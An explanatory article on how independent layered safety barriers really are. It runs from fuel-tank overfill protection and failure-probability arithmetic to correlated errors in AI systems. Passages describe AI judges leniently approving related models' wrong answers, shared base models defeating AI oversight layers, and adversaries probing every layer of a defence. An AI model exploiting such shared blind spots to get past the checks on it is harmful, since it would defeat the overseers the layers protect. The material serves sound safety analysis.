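# Independence of layered safety barriers in operations that use automation and AI

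## Layered safety barriers and where AI enters them

Hazardous operations, such as running a chemical plant, an airliner or a hospital, usually have several defences in a row, so that if one fails, another can still prevent an accident. Engineers call each defence a safety barrier, or layer. A barrier can be a device, a procedure or a human action meant to stop a hazard from causing harm. How well the barriers protect depends on how often each one fails and whether they fail together. Automation, and more recently artificial intelligence, now performs part of the function of many barriers, and it may affect both factors.

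Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, found no definition of the term common to all industries and proposed a broad one: any means, physical or not, that people have planned in order to prevent, control or mitigate an accident. A pipe on an oil platform exists to carry oil, but its wall counts as a barrier because its designers also meant it to keep the oil in. A lucky change of wind does not count, because nobody planned it.

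### A fuel tank and its barriers

A petrol tank shows how barriers follow one another. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes a typical tank that receives petrol from ships about fifty times a year, with each transfer taking roughly a day. The accident to avoid is an overfill, in which petrol runs over the top and forms a vapour cloud that ignites. This happened in December 2005 at Buncefield, a British fuel terminal, where the explosion destroyed much of the site and damaged nearby buildings.

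Ordinary control comes first. Before the ship berths, staff choose a tank with enough free space and work out which valves lead to it. During the transfer, an automatic gauge measures the level. A control-room operator follows the reading, closes the tank valve at the planned level and has the ship stop its pumps. This is enough on most deliveries. Occasionally something goes wrong, such as the gauge sticking or someone opening the valves to a full tank. The later barriers are then needed, and engineers call an occasion on which a barrier has to work a "demand".

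Those barriers detect the rising level and stop the flow. A high-level alarm alerts the control-room operator, who shuts the valve. A field operator checks the tank at set intervals without using the gauge. Finally, an automatic trip uses a separate level switch to cut off the flow without waiting for anyone to act. In *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, Sakharov (2026) describes the same separation at CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, where the ATLAS detector has a dedicated safety system that can bring equipment to a safe state independently of the routine controls.

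Once petrol overflows the tank, only mitigating barriers are left: gas detectors, warnings, evacuation, and the bund, a wall around the tank that holds spilled liquid. Their usefulness depends on the type of harm. In *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), the Process Safety Leadership Group, a British panel of specialists from industry and the regulator, notes that a bund will not prevent a vapour cloud but may well protect the groundwater. Other industries divide the sequence slightly differently. *Common safety barrier definitions*, from the International Union of Railways, lists prevention, recovery and mitigation barriers, where recovery barriers act just before a loss of control.

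### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

Safety engineers call this layering of barriers defence in depth. The nuclear industry developed the concept, and other high-risk industries adopted it. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023) quote the US nuclear regulator's definition, which calls for several independent layers so that a plant never depends on one alone. They illustrate it with an accident in January 1961, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear weapons, one of which began its detonation process. The fall had disengaged one of that bomb's four safety mechanisms and the aircraft's break-up had disabled two more, but the fourth, a low-voltage switch, kept it from detonating.

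Ee and colleagues take the case as a warning against relying on one or a few layers. It illustrates the danger of shared causes at least as well, because a single event, the loss of the aircraft, caused three of the four mechanisms to fail.

The best-known picture of layered defence is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model, which *Patient safety in dentistry* dates to 1990. Each barrier is a slice of cheese and its weaknesses are the holes. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* describes the holes as opening and closing at random, with harm following when they all happen to line up. Some holes are what Reason called active failures, the errors and violations of frontline workers. Others are latent failures, which *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* traces to poor management decisions or flawed technological design.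 Because the picture is easy to remember, it is also easy to trust too much on the role of chance, which had little to do with how the holes lined up at Goldsboro.

### When a layer counts

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) estimates how often an accident will occur despite the layers meant to prevent it. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, and several companies, including Dow, developed it in the 1990s, and it became the recommended method for British fuel tanks after Buncefield. An analyst takes one accident, lists the events that could start it and estimates how often each occurs. The analyst then multiplies each frequency by the probabilities that the relevant layers fail. Each layer's probability of failure on demand is the share of demands on which it fails.

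Not every safeguard earns a place in the multiplication. The Leadership Group sets three conditions:

- The layer must be effective, which means that it can detect the danger, settle what to do and act in time. A high-level alarm on its own fails this test, because a horn does not close a valve.
- It must be independent of the event that started the trouble and of every other layer.
- It must be auditable, so that the site can test whether it still works.

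The simplest form of the method applies the second condition strictly and gives no separate credit to a layer that shares a sensor, an operator or a valve with another layer. A more detailed analysis may accept "sufficient" independence, but the analyst then has to work through the ways each part can fail.

The reason for this severity is arithmetic. Suppose that three barriers each fail on one demand in ten. If they are independent, meaning that the failure of one leaves the others' chances of failing unchanged, the analyst may multiply:

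0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

If three barriers each fail on one demand in ten, and they fail independently, one demand in a thousand gets through all three. If they always fail together, the second and third add nothing, and one demand in ten gets through. The protection differs by a factor of a hundred, even though each barrier's individual record is the same. On Chambers's tank, staff line up the wrong tank once in 200 transfers, or once every four years at fifty transfers a year. The mistake ends in an overflow about once in 4,000 years if the three barriers are independent, but about once in 40 years if they always fail together.

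Chambers's own calculation falls between those extremes. He gives the alarm with its operator, the field check and the trip a failure probability of one in ten each. But the alarm uses the same gauge that the operator relies on for ordinary control. If a stuck gauge causes the overfill, the alarm cannot sound, so Chambers sets its failure probability to one. That leaves two working layers, and one demand in a hundred gets past them instead of one in a thousand. If a wrongly opened valve causes the overfill, the gauge still works, so the alarm's failure probability stays at one in ten.

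Summed over five causes, with allowances for ignition and calm weather, the example gives an explosion about once in 46,000 years. The target is once in ten million, so the site would need a further safety system that fails on no more than about one demand in 220. (Chambers chose values typical of the studies he had reviewed and does not endorse them for use elsewhere.)

Even this careful example includes two layers that are not independent. The field operator who finds the level too high stops the transfer by setting off the trip, which is also the third layer. If the trip's shut-off valve sticks, both layers fail, so the strict rule would not allow a factor of ten for each. Such dependence is easy to miss. When the British regulator sampled the assessments that sites had made after Buncefield, it found fundamental errors in how they had counted independent layers, according to a paper published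 by UKOPA, the British pipeline operators' association.

### People, procedures and upkeep

An alarm protects the tank only if an operator hears it, understands it and has time to respond. Safety specialists call such a combination socio-technical because equipment, people and the organisation around them produce the protection jointly. *§ 5 Barriers*, a rule from Norway's petroleum regulator, Havtil, divides a barrier into technical elements (equipment), organisational elements (personnel with defined roles and competence) and operational elements (the actions those people must take). Where more than one barrier is needed, the rule requires "sufficient independence" between them. According to the guidance, a single fault should not be able to impair several important barriers at once.

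*Principles for barrier management in the petroleum industry* (2017), published by the regulator under its former name, the Petroleum Safety Authority, condenses the three kinds of element into one question: who does what with which equipment? In a gas leak, for example, detectors automatically cut off ignition sources and shut down production, and a control-room operator can then release the pressure by hand. The valves and the panel are technical elements, the operator is an organisational one, and starting the release is an operational one. The Authority explained this at length because its audits kept finding companies that had catalogued their hardware and largely left out the people.

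Procedures and maintenance also affect barriers, though specialists disagree on how to classify them. The Petroleum Safety Authority counts the action someone performs by following a written procedure as a barrier element, but not the procedure itself. Sklet likewise treats the testing of gas detectors as an influence on a barrier, separate from the barrier itself. The distinction matters little for the tank. A trip whose switch nobody has tested may have failed without anyone knowing, and a field operator with too many other duties will skip the check. A single management decision that appears on no diagram of the tank, such as a cut in staff, can cause both weaknesses.

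Dividing work between people and machines requires weighing their different weaknesses. According to the Authority, technical systems are always in place and handle many signals quickly, but they deal poorly with situations that nobody defined in advance. People see new patterns and improvise, but they also misread complex situations and act slowly. The Authority expected the division of work between them to keep changing.

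### Where AI can sit along the chain

AI is one of the things now moving it. Conventional automation follows rules that engineers wrote, while most current AI learns its behaviour from data, and plants can use either at almost any point in a chain of barriers. Britain's Health and Safety Executive drew on about 250 cases of AI in regulated industries. It found four main areas of use, according to HSE Review's *UK examines AI in workplace safety* (2025): maintenance, safety management (risk assessment and the analysis of incidents, for example), the control of equipment and process plant, and the monitoring of workplaces and employees. PERA's *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* adds some less visible routes, such as a system that adjusts the objectives for which a plant optimises, or one that shapes the operator's understanding of plant conditions. On the petrol tank, the possibilities would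 look something like this:

| Task | What a system could do at the tank | Barrier it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting | Forecast when the tank will be full | Ordinary control |
| Acting | Slow the flow or close the valve | Ordinary control |
| Filtering alarms | Rank alarms and hold back apparent nuisances | Alarm and operator |
| Advising | Propose a response to the operator | Alarm and operator |
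| Checking | Compare the gauge with the flow, or scan camera images for a spill | Field check, overflow detection |
| Planning maintenance | Choose which switches and valves technicians test next | Gauge, trip, detectors |
| Analysing incidents | Sort near-miss reports and suggest causes | Any of them, on later deliveries |

By 2009, tank operators already had software that scheduled transfers and flagged stuck gauges. The Leadership Group decided not to count such aids as layers, mainly because they typically rely on the same operator who has to stop the transfer anyway. The aids could make that operator more reliable, and the analysis could reflect that, but they did not add a barrier. The Group also told sites to look for operators who had come to depend on the aid to know when to act. Both points apply unchanged to an AI adviser in the control room.

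Suppose a site buys one system to forecast the filling time, filter the alarms and advise the operator. A ship then pumps much faster than any in the system's training data. The system predicts that the tank will fill an hour later than it does, suppresses a genuine high-level alarm as premature, and advises the operator to continue. If the same system also sets the test dates for the trip, its errors can also affect the trip, the one device that engineers deliberately wired separately from everything else.

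An image-recognition system that watches the tank through a camera could add a layer of protection largely independent of the level gauge. It takes no data from the gauge, and the conditions that defeat it, such as fog or a dirty lens, have little to do with a stuck level sensor. The Leadership Group gives no credit for occasional, ad hoc checks of the tank, but a continuous camera watch might earn some, provided it leads to a timely shut-off through a valve that no other layer uses.

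AI may add a barrier that has different weaknesses and stops some of the demands the others let through, or it may link existing barriers so that one error passes through several of them. A single installation can do both, and the balance can differ between kinds of demand. It is hard to predict the effect at a site from the AI component alone. A report for Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) recommends examining the entire system around such a component before the component itself. It also notes that operators may have to supervise the AI and diagnose its faults as they emerge. This is an extra duty for people who may already be part of another barrier.

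## What it means for barriers to be independent

The multiplication in layer of protection analysis requires independent barriers, but engineers use the word "independent" in at least four senses:

- No shared parts: each barrier has its own sensor, power supply, wiring and valve.
- No influence: the failure of one barrier does not make another fail.
- Separate organisations: different companies or teams design, build or run the barriers.
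- Statistical independence: learning that one barrier has failed does not change the probability that the other fails too.

Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities is justified only if the failures are statistically independent, but people easily confuse this with other senses of "independent". Littlewood (1996), in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, recalls builders of backup software who had teams work "independently" to produce "independent" programs, and expected those programs to fail "independently".

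### Separate barriers that fail together

Littlewood's example is an emergency cooling system with two similar pumps, either of which can do the job alone. The pumps share no parts, but they share an operating environment, including the maintenance policy. Suppose that one environment in ten is harsh enough to stop every pump of this type, and that no pump fails in the other nine. Each pump then fails a tenth of the time, but the two always fail together, so the pair also fails a tenth of the time and the second pump adds no reliability.

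Barriers that are separate copies of one design are not independent, because they can fail in the same way. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Popov, in *Mitigating potential deviations*, a guide to safety in self-driving vehicles, cite the North American blackout of 2003, in which backup systems failed in the same way as the primary ones because they were too similar.

*A note on reliability estimation of functionally diverse systems* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 1999) argues that giving two barriers different inputs is not sufficient to make their failures independent. Its example is a plant with two automatic shutdown channels, one of which reads only temperature and the other only pressure. In a real emergency, temperature and pressure are unlikely to vary independently, so both channels will tend to meet extreme readings on the same occasions. If each handles extreme readings badly, they will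 tend to fail together. The paper still recommends using different inputs.

Barriers that don't influence one another can still fail together. A camera that watches a petrol tank and a field operator who walks round it don't affect each other, but thick fog can hide a spill from both.

Separate organisations can make the same mistake without any contact. If two firms build shutdown systems to the same specification and it omits a type of emergency, both systems will probably omit it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes a similar point about IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software that specifies technical, managerial and financial independence between developer and checker. Two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same AI model, with the same blind spots. Organisational separation can also weaken other defences. According to Littlewood, Popov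 and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, Boeing decided against separately written flight software for its 777 because the necessary restrictions on communication would have weakened a defence against errors in the requirements.

### On average, and on a given demand

Probability theory shows what these cases have in common. Take a particular demand x, such as one overpressure or one X-ray, described in as much detail as anyone likes. Let a(x) be the probability that barrier A fails on it, and b(x) the probability that barrier B does. The barriers are independent given the demand if, for every x,

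P(both fail on x) = a(x) × b(x)

They are independent on average if the multiplication also works for a demand drawn at random from the usual mix. Writing P_A and P_B for the overall failure probabilities, that means

P(both fail) = P_A × P_B

The petrol tank analysis requires barriers to fail independently on average across demands. Keeping barriers apart can at best make them fail independently given a particular demand, which is weaker.

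The NASA memorandum *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) uses two coins to show how events can be dependent even when neither affects the other. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. Someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the results were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. They actually do so 26% of the time, the average of 0.4 × 0.4 and 0.6 × 0.6. A tail on one coin is slight evidence that the condition favours tails, which makes a tail on the other more likely.

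The general formula takes three lines of algebra. Write a(x) = P_A + u(x) and b(x) = P_B + v(x), so that u(x) and v(x) measure how much worse than usual each barrier does on demand x. Multiplying out gives

a(x) × b(x) = P_A × P_B + P_A × v(x) + P_B × u(x) + u(x) × v(x)

Now average over all demands, weighting each by how often it occurs. The deviations u and v average to zero by construction, so the two middle terms vanish:

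P(both fail) = P_A × P_B + average of [u(x) × v(x)]

The last term is the covariance of a(x) and b(x). It is positive if the barriers tend to do badly on the same demands, and negative if each tends to do well where the other does badly.

An invented example shows how large it can be. Suppose that 90% of demands are easy and 10% are hard. Each of two barriers misses 5% of the easy demands and 55% of the hard ones, so each misses 10% overall:

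0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.10

Multiplying the averages predicts that both miss 1% of demands. But if the barriers are independent given the demand, the correct sum is

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.0325

The two barriers fail together on 3.25% of demands. Of this, 1 percentage point is the product of their average failure rates and 2.25 points are covariance. About 93% of the joint failures occur on hard demands.

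The same result follows from calculating how one barrier's failure changes the other's chance of failing. A demand has a 10% chance of being hard. Once barrier A has missed it, that chance rises to 55%, because hard demands account for 5.5 of A's 10 misses per hundred demands. Barrier B's chance of missing the same demand therefore rises from 10% to 32.5%.

All this assumes independence given the demand. If the barriers share a valve, or one disturbs the other, they will fail together more often than a(x) × b(x) even on a fixed demand, and the formula needs one more term for that remaining dependence. Separating the parts and blocking the influence can remove the extra term. It does nothing about the covariance, because the demands stay as hard as they were. (The boundary between the two terms depends on the description of the demand. An analyst who includes "the shared valve is stuck" in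 x moves the valve's contribution into the covariance.)

### Demands that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee asked whether programs written by teams that never communicate would fail independently. They treated each development project as a random draw from the population of all programs that might be written for a given task, and defined the difficulty of an input as the share of that population that fails on it. Two programs drawn separately fail independently on any given input, which is about the strongest meaning one could give to "independently developed".

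The two programs still fail together more often than the product of their average failure probabilities. Both come from the same population, so a(x) and b(x) are the same function, and their covariance is the variance of that function. This variance is positive unless every input that occurs in use is equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee thought equal difficulty unlikely in most applications, and experiments on separately written programs have since found the excess of joint failures that their model predicts.

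A low failure rate does not prevent this effect. The 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues includes a contrived example in which 99% of inputs are so easy that no program ever fails on them. On each of the rest, a randomly drawn program has a 10% to 70% chance of failing. Overall, a single program fails on 0.58% of inputs, and both programs in a pair fail on 0.37%. Multiplying the individual failure rates would give about 0.003%, which is too low by a factor of about 110 because almost all the failures occur on a few inputs. Adding a second program still removes more than a third of the failures, which may well justify its cost.

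Eckhardt and Lee analyzed hypothetical cases with more programs and a majority vote. In one, a single program fails on two inputs in ten thousand. If the programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure probability below one in a billion. When difficulty varies across inputs in the way they assumed, it takes seventeen.

The argument applies to hardware as well as software. R. P. Hughes reached a very similar model for hardware in 1987, with harsh environments in place of difficult inputs, and Littlewood's pump example comes from that work. The argument also extends beyond accidents of programming or weather to techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) compares seven of these techniques against seven conditions under which they fail, to find out how far they share weaknesses.

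Eckhardt and Lee's theorem is about averages over many possible programs, so a particular pair may still fail on entirely different inputs. Separate development does not establish that they do, so someone has to check.

### Barriers with different weaknesses

The pessimistic result depends on the same cases being difficult for both barriers. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped that assumption. In their model, programs can be developed by different methods, for instance using different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and the covariance between two such functions can be negative.

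Return to the invented barriers. Keep the original one, which misses 5% of easy demands and 55% of hard ones, but replace its partner with a barrier that misses 11% of the easy demands and only 1% of the hard ones. The new partner also misses 10% overall:

0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.10

Together the two now miss

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 0.55 × 0.01 = 0.0055

That is 0.55%, about a sixth of the earlier 3.25% and lower than the 1% that independence would give, although neither barrier is better on its own than those in the first pair. The covariance is −0.45%.

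A second barrier can be useful even if it performs poorly on its own. Suppose it misses 70% of easy demands and 1% of hard ones, and so fails on 63% of all demands. When it is paired with the original barrier, the two together let through 3.2% of demands. That is slightly less than the original and a second copy of it would let through, even though the copy alone fails only 10% of the time. A purchaser who picks the two barriers with the best individual records may therefore choose badly.

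But if the partner missed 80% of the easy demands, the pair would do worse than two copies of the original. Littlewood and colleagues stress that difference has to be balanced against individual quality, and add that its benefit depends on how the system combines its barriers. Other things being equal, difference helps when any one barrier can stop the accident, but they show that mixing methods can make the system perform worse when two out of three barriers must agree.

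It is much easier to show that negative covariance is possible than to show that a given plant has it. Littlewood and Miller calculated a negative correlation from one set of experimental data, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. In 2001 they saw no way to justify assuming a negative value in a real application. It is safer to expect that deliberate differences between two barriers make the covariance smaller than for two barriers of the same kind, but still positive.

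How far below that a designer can get depends largely on what the designer knows about the barriers' weaknesses. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) distinguishes simple separation from two kinds of diversity. In "forced diversity", designers make the barriers differ and hope that the weaknesses differ too. In "tailored diversity", they know the weaknesses and choose barriers to cover them. The invented partner is an example of tailored diversity, because it is strong exactly where the original is weak. Forced diversity may be the most a designer can achieve with a complex program or an AI model, because nobody has fully mapped its weaknesses.

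### Common causes and cascades

Engineers usually describe dependence in terms of events rather than covariance, and they distinguish common-cause failures from cascading failures. In a common-cause failure, one cause directly affects several barriers. For example, if a technician calibrates a tank's level gauge and its separate trip switch with the same faulty instrument, both will respond too late, even though neither affected the other. In a cascading failure, one barrier's failure causes the next to fail, as when a short circuit in the gauge cuts off the trip switch's power supply.

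The distinction affects what people can rely on when a contract or safety case calls barriers "independent". ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electronic safety, uses the term "freedom from interference". Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, quotes the standard's definition of this term as the absence of cascading failures that could lead to the violation of a safety requirement. Common causes have no bearing on it, as exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms* explains. A supplier could therefore truthfully report freedom from interference between two channels that run the same faulty program.

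Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide a common cause into two parts. The root cause is the basic defect, here the faulty instrument. The coupling factor is whatever exposes several barriers to that defect, here the use of one instrument and one technician for both. Barriers can also be coupled by sharing a design, software, procedures or a location. Removing a root cause also makes each barrier more reliable on its own, while removing a coupling factor may reduce joint failures without changing how often each barrier fails, so a review of individual failure rates can miss the benefit.

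Specialists have never agreed on one definition of common-cause failure. The IEC, the international standards body for electrical technology, defines it as multiple failures from a single cause among items that people would otherwise consider independent. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines it by shared root causes and, in plant models, limits the category to significant dependencies whose mechanisms analysts have not represented explicitly. For example, a shared power supply no longer belongs in the category once analysts include it explicitly in the model.

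Hard demands don't fit neatly into either route. Fog, for example, makes both the camera and the field operator more likely to miss a spill, but on a given foggy day one of them may notice it. Littlewood still counts cases where both fail as common-mode failures, and explains them by the variation in conditions. An analyst who looks only for single events that disable every barrier will overlook them.

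### The beta factor

Analysts usually add an allowance for common causes of failure that they cannot model one by one. The most widely used allowance is the beta factor, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause, where a channel is one of several devices that do the same job.

Suppose that two channels each fail on 1% of demands and that beta is 0.1. Shared causes then account for 0.1% of demands, and on those both channels fail. The remaining 0.9% of failures in each channel are independent, so they coincide on 0.009 × 0.009, or about 0.008%. In total,

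0.1% + 0.008% ≈ 0.11%

If the channels were fully independent, the probability of joint failure would be 0.01%. Because a tenth of each channel's failures have a shared cause, joint failure is about eleven times as likely, and shared causes account for over 90% of the total. Adding a third identical channel would only reduce the probability from 0.108% to just over 0.1%, since a shared cause in this model disables every channel at once.

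Rausand and Lundteigen's formula for periodically tested equipment also gives 0.11%, with a small complication. Hidden faults accumulate between tests, so both channels are least reliable just before a test. If technicians test them on the same day, even failures without a shared cause coincide about a third more often than a calculation from the averages would give. Time since the last test has the same effect as difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model.

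Typical values of beta vary widely. In a checklist attached to IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, beta ranges from 0.5% to 5% for the logic unit and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for final devices such as valves. Littlewood cites earlier hardware research, which had data for values between 7% and 40%. In an example from that research, a system needs two of its three channels to work and may fail at most once in a thousand demands. Each channel could fail on up to 1.8% of demands if the channels failed independently, but on only about 0.5% with realistic common causes of failure.

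Littlewood's main doubt is whether beta stays constant when the channels improve. If better maintenance reduces each channel's failures from 1% to 0.2% of demands but removes only failures with unshared causes, an analyst who keeps beta at 0.1 will predict joint failure on 0.02% of demands. The true figure is still 0.1%, because the shared causes remain, and beta has risen to 0.5. There was little hard evidence on whether real improvements behave like this, so a claim that better components have made a system proportionately safer needs separate support.

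Beta also cannot represent barriers that cover each other's weaknesses, because it is a fraction and cannot be negative. A beta of about 0.27 reproduces the 3.25% figure for the invented pair of similar barriers, but only while one demand in ten is hard.

### When the mix of demands changes

Ghanem defines independence as a property of a pair of roles under a given distribution of situations, so a pair can lose it when the mix of situations changes, even if neither member does. The table shows this with the invented barriers, keeping their miss rates on easy and hard demands fixed and changing only the share of demands that are hard. In the "similar pair", each barrier misses 5% of easy demands and 55% of hard ones. The "complementary pair" combines one of these barriers with the barrier that misses 11% of easy demands and 1% of hard ones.

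| Hard demands | Each similar barrier misses | Product of the two | Similar pair misses | Complementary pair misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.55% |
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 3.25% | 0.55% |
| 30% | 20% | 4% | 9.25% | 0.55% |
| 100% | 55% | 30.25% | 30.25% | 0.55% |

When hard demands go from 10% to 30% of the total, the failure rate of each similar barrier doubles, but the rate of joint failures nearly triples. The beta needed to reproduce the joint failure rate rises from 0.27 to about 0.39. This could happen without any change to the barriers or their certificates, for example if a fuel terminal starts to receive faster ships or a hospital starts to treat sicker patients.

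The complementary pair stays at 0.55% throughout only because of the numbers chosen here (0.05 × 0.11 happens to equal 0.55 × 0.01), but pairs of barriers with opposite weaknesses do generally depend less on the mix of demands. However, the similar pair does better in the top row, where every demand is easy.

The top and bottom rows show that independent barriers can still be inadequate. If all demands are equally hard, the covariance is zero and the similar barriers are perfectly independent, yet they let through 30% of demands. Independence means only that multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities gives the correct probability that they all fail.

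### When an adversary picks the demand

The demands considered so far arrive by chance, but an intruder or saboteur chooses them. Littlewood and Strigini defend the use of probability even here, because the defender is uncertain about what the attacker will do and the attacker is uncertain about the system. But the attacker now controls the mix of demands, so an average over last year's mix may be worthless. The relevant figure is the worst case, the highest value of a(x) × b(x) that the attacker can find. It is 30.25% for the similar barriers and 0.55% for the complementary ones.

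In the worst case, software can be certain to fail. Littlewood and colleagues explain in their 2001 review that once a program has failed on a particular input, it will, in principle, fail on that input every time until someone removes the fault. Two programs might both fail on only one input in a billion. That overlap is negligible if inputs arrive at random, but an adversary who finds such an input can use it repeatedly to make both programs fail.

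This is the basis of a general objection to layered defence. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) argues that an intelligent adversary can probe every layer and aim at the weakest point of each. If the adversary is capable enough, it can overcome any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. In that case, the money would be better spent on one highly secure layer. In a comment on the essay, Chris Leong compared weak layers to six children lined up in front of a tank. Littlewood and Strigini describe an older version of the objection from computer security, in which critics say that an attacker who can defeat one defence will have no trouble with two copies of it.

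The complaint is largely right about layers that are copies of each other. For other layers, it depends on how much additional work each one creates for an attacker. Littlewood and Strigini consider the internet's root name servers, thirteen sets of machines at the top of its address system, any one of which could in principle keep the service going. Someone attacking all the sites physically would have to overcome them one by one, which would take close to thirteen times the effort of attacking one. But an attacker who had discovered a single defect present in all of them would need almost no extra effort.

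A layer can also be useful without stopping an attack. OscarD accepts that a weak layer may delay an adversary, reveal that an attack is under way and use up the attacker's resources. He also accepts that layers with little correlation can be valuable even if each blocks only a small share of attacks. A rough calculation with the invented barriers supports this. The calculation assumes that the chance of success doesn't depend on earlier attempts, that the intruder always chooses a hard demand, and that each failed attempt carries a 10% risk of discovery, which ends the attack. The intruder eventually gets past the similar pair about 81% of the time and the complementary pair about 5% of the time.

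That reply depends on failed attempts having consequences for the adversary. An adversary who can practise on a private copy of both barriers can fail without raising an alarm or losing anything, so the delay and the warning disappear. The outcome then depends on whether any demand defeats both barriers and whether the adversary can find it. Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers do not treat layers as a choice between many weak barriers and one strong one, since even a very good barrier should have a backup. OscarD answered that the choice is unavoidable because budgets are limited. On a fixed budget, the case for a second layer is strongest where attacks that defeat the first layer are of little use against the second, and where somebody is watching for failed attempts.

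## AI components that share data, models or suppliers

AI components that exchange no signals in operation can still fail together if they were built the same way, follow the same instructions or receive the same information. Six shared factors matter most for safety barriers: training data, base model, training method and supplier, tools and configuration, sensors and data feeds, and the specification.

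### Six routes to a shared failure

A model learns from examples, so it may perform poorly on cases the examples leave out. Suppose different firms supply a car's pedestrian detector and its emergency braking system, but both train on the same public collection of street photographs. If the collection contains almost no wheelchair users at night, both systems may fail to detect one. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine language models (AI systems trained on text, such as those behind chatbots). At least 62% of the programs had security weaknesses, and the models made broadly the same errors.

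Many companies adapt an existing model, called a base model, instead of training their own. A hospital might buy a prescription checker from one company and an AI assistant for pharmacists from another without knowing that both are adapted from the same base model, which misreads a certain dose abbreviation. A shared base model can be hard to detect from outside. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of several hundred models. When two related models from Meta were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 97% of the time. For a Google model and one from a company called Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

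A supplier may also train different base models in the same way. If it trains all its hospital products to avoid false alarms, its patient monitor and triage tool may both miss a patient with faint early signs of sepsis. Kim and colleagues found that, after allowing for accuracy, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different companies, by about 7 percentage points in one dataset and 2 in another.

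An AI model can also be lenient when it checks a related model's answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had one of Alibaba's Qwen models mark other models' answers. It accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Meta's Llama, even though Llama was more accurate when the questions were multiple-choice (51% correct, against 41% for the smaller Qwen model).

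Different models can still depend on the same tools and settings. At a fuel terminal, an AI adviser and an AI that checks its advice might both look up a tank's safe filling height in the same document store. If engineers lower the limit but nobody updates the store, both models will use the old height, and the checker will approve the adviser's mistake even if the models come from different suppliers.

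Shared sensors and data feeds can also make components fail together. A vehicle's driving software and its safety monitor may both rely on one camera, which low sun can blind. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models traded in simulated financial markets. When the models received misleading information, they failed together, and the market's tracking error was five to seven times what random noise alone produced. Using models from more suppliers did not address the main cause. It is not yet known whether the same happens outside simulated markets.

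Two components can also fail together because they correctly implement the same faulty specification. If the requirements for an infusion pump were written for adult patients, the dosing software and the separate program that checks its doses may both get a newborn's dose wrong. Both programs meet the specification, so checking them against it will not reveal the problem.

Changing the supplier removes only some of these links, since two suppliers may well have trained models on the same public text. The remaining dependence has to be measured by experiment, and the best-known experiment used human programmers.

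### An experiment from 1986, repeated with AI agents

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the majority's answer is used. In the experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides, from radar points and a list of geometric conditions, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Every version had to pass 200 test cases and then ran on a million random ones. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. A later analysis traced most of the joint failures to a few kinds of fault, chiefly in geometric calculations.

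Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered them. Knight and Leveson's conclusion had been fairly narrow. In the passage that the engineering writer Jack Ganssle quotes, they rejected independence "for the particular problem that was programmed for this experiment".

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents, which use a language model to write, run and correct code (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 attempts. Twelve attempts produced no program to test, five programs crashed immediately and four gave wrong answers in the 200-case screening. They then tested the other 48 on a million random cases. A program failed a case if any of its 241 output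 values was wrong.

Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed, but the rest often failed together. At least two programs failed on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. The excess was even larger within each language. Among the 17 programs in Rust, for example, at least two failed on 419 cases, compared with about five expected. Using different agent tools did not prevent shared failures. In 87 of the 158 pairs of programs that came from different tools and each failed at least once, both programs failed on exactly the same cases.

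Most of the faulty programs failed on two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through them is enormous, so the program wrongly reports that they do not fit. This geometry is easy to get wrong, and nothing in the specification called for the incorrect calculation.

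Two other conditions were ambiguous because they involve an angle that a programmer can measure from either side. In exact arithmetic, the choice of side doesn't affect the answer. But every agent had received the same routine for comparing numbers, which ignores differences that are small relative to the numbers themselves, so in borderline cases the answer depends on the side chosen. The ambiguity did harm only in combination with this shared routine, and the side chosen in the reference program determined which programs counted as wrong.

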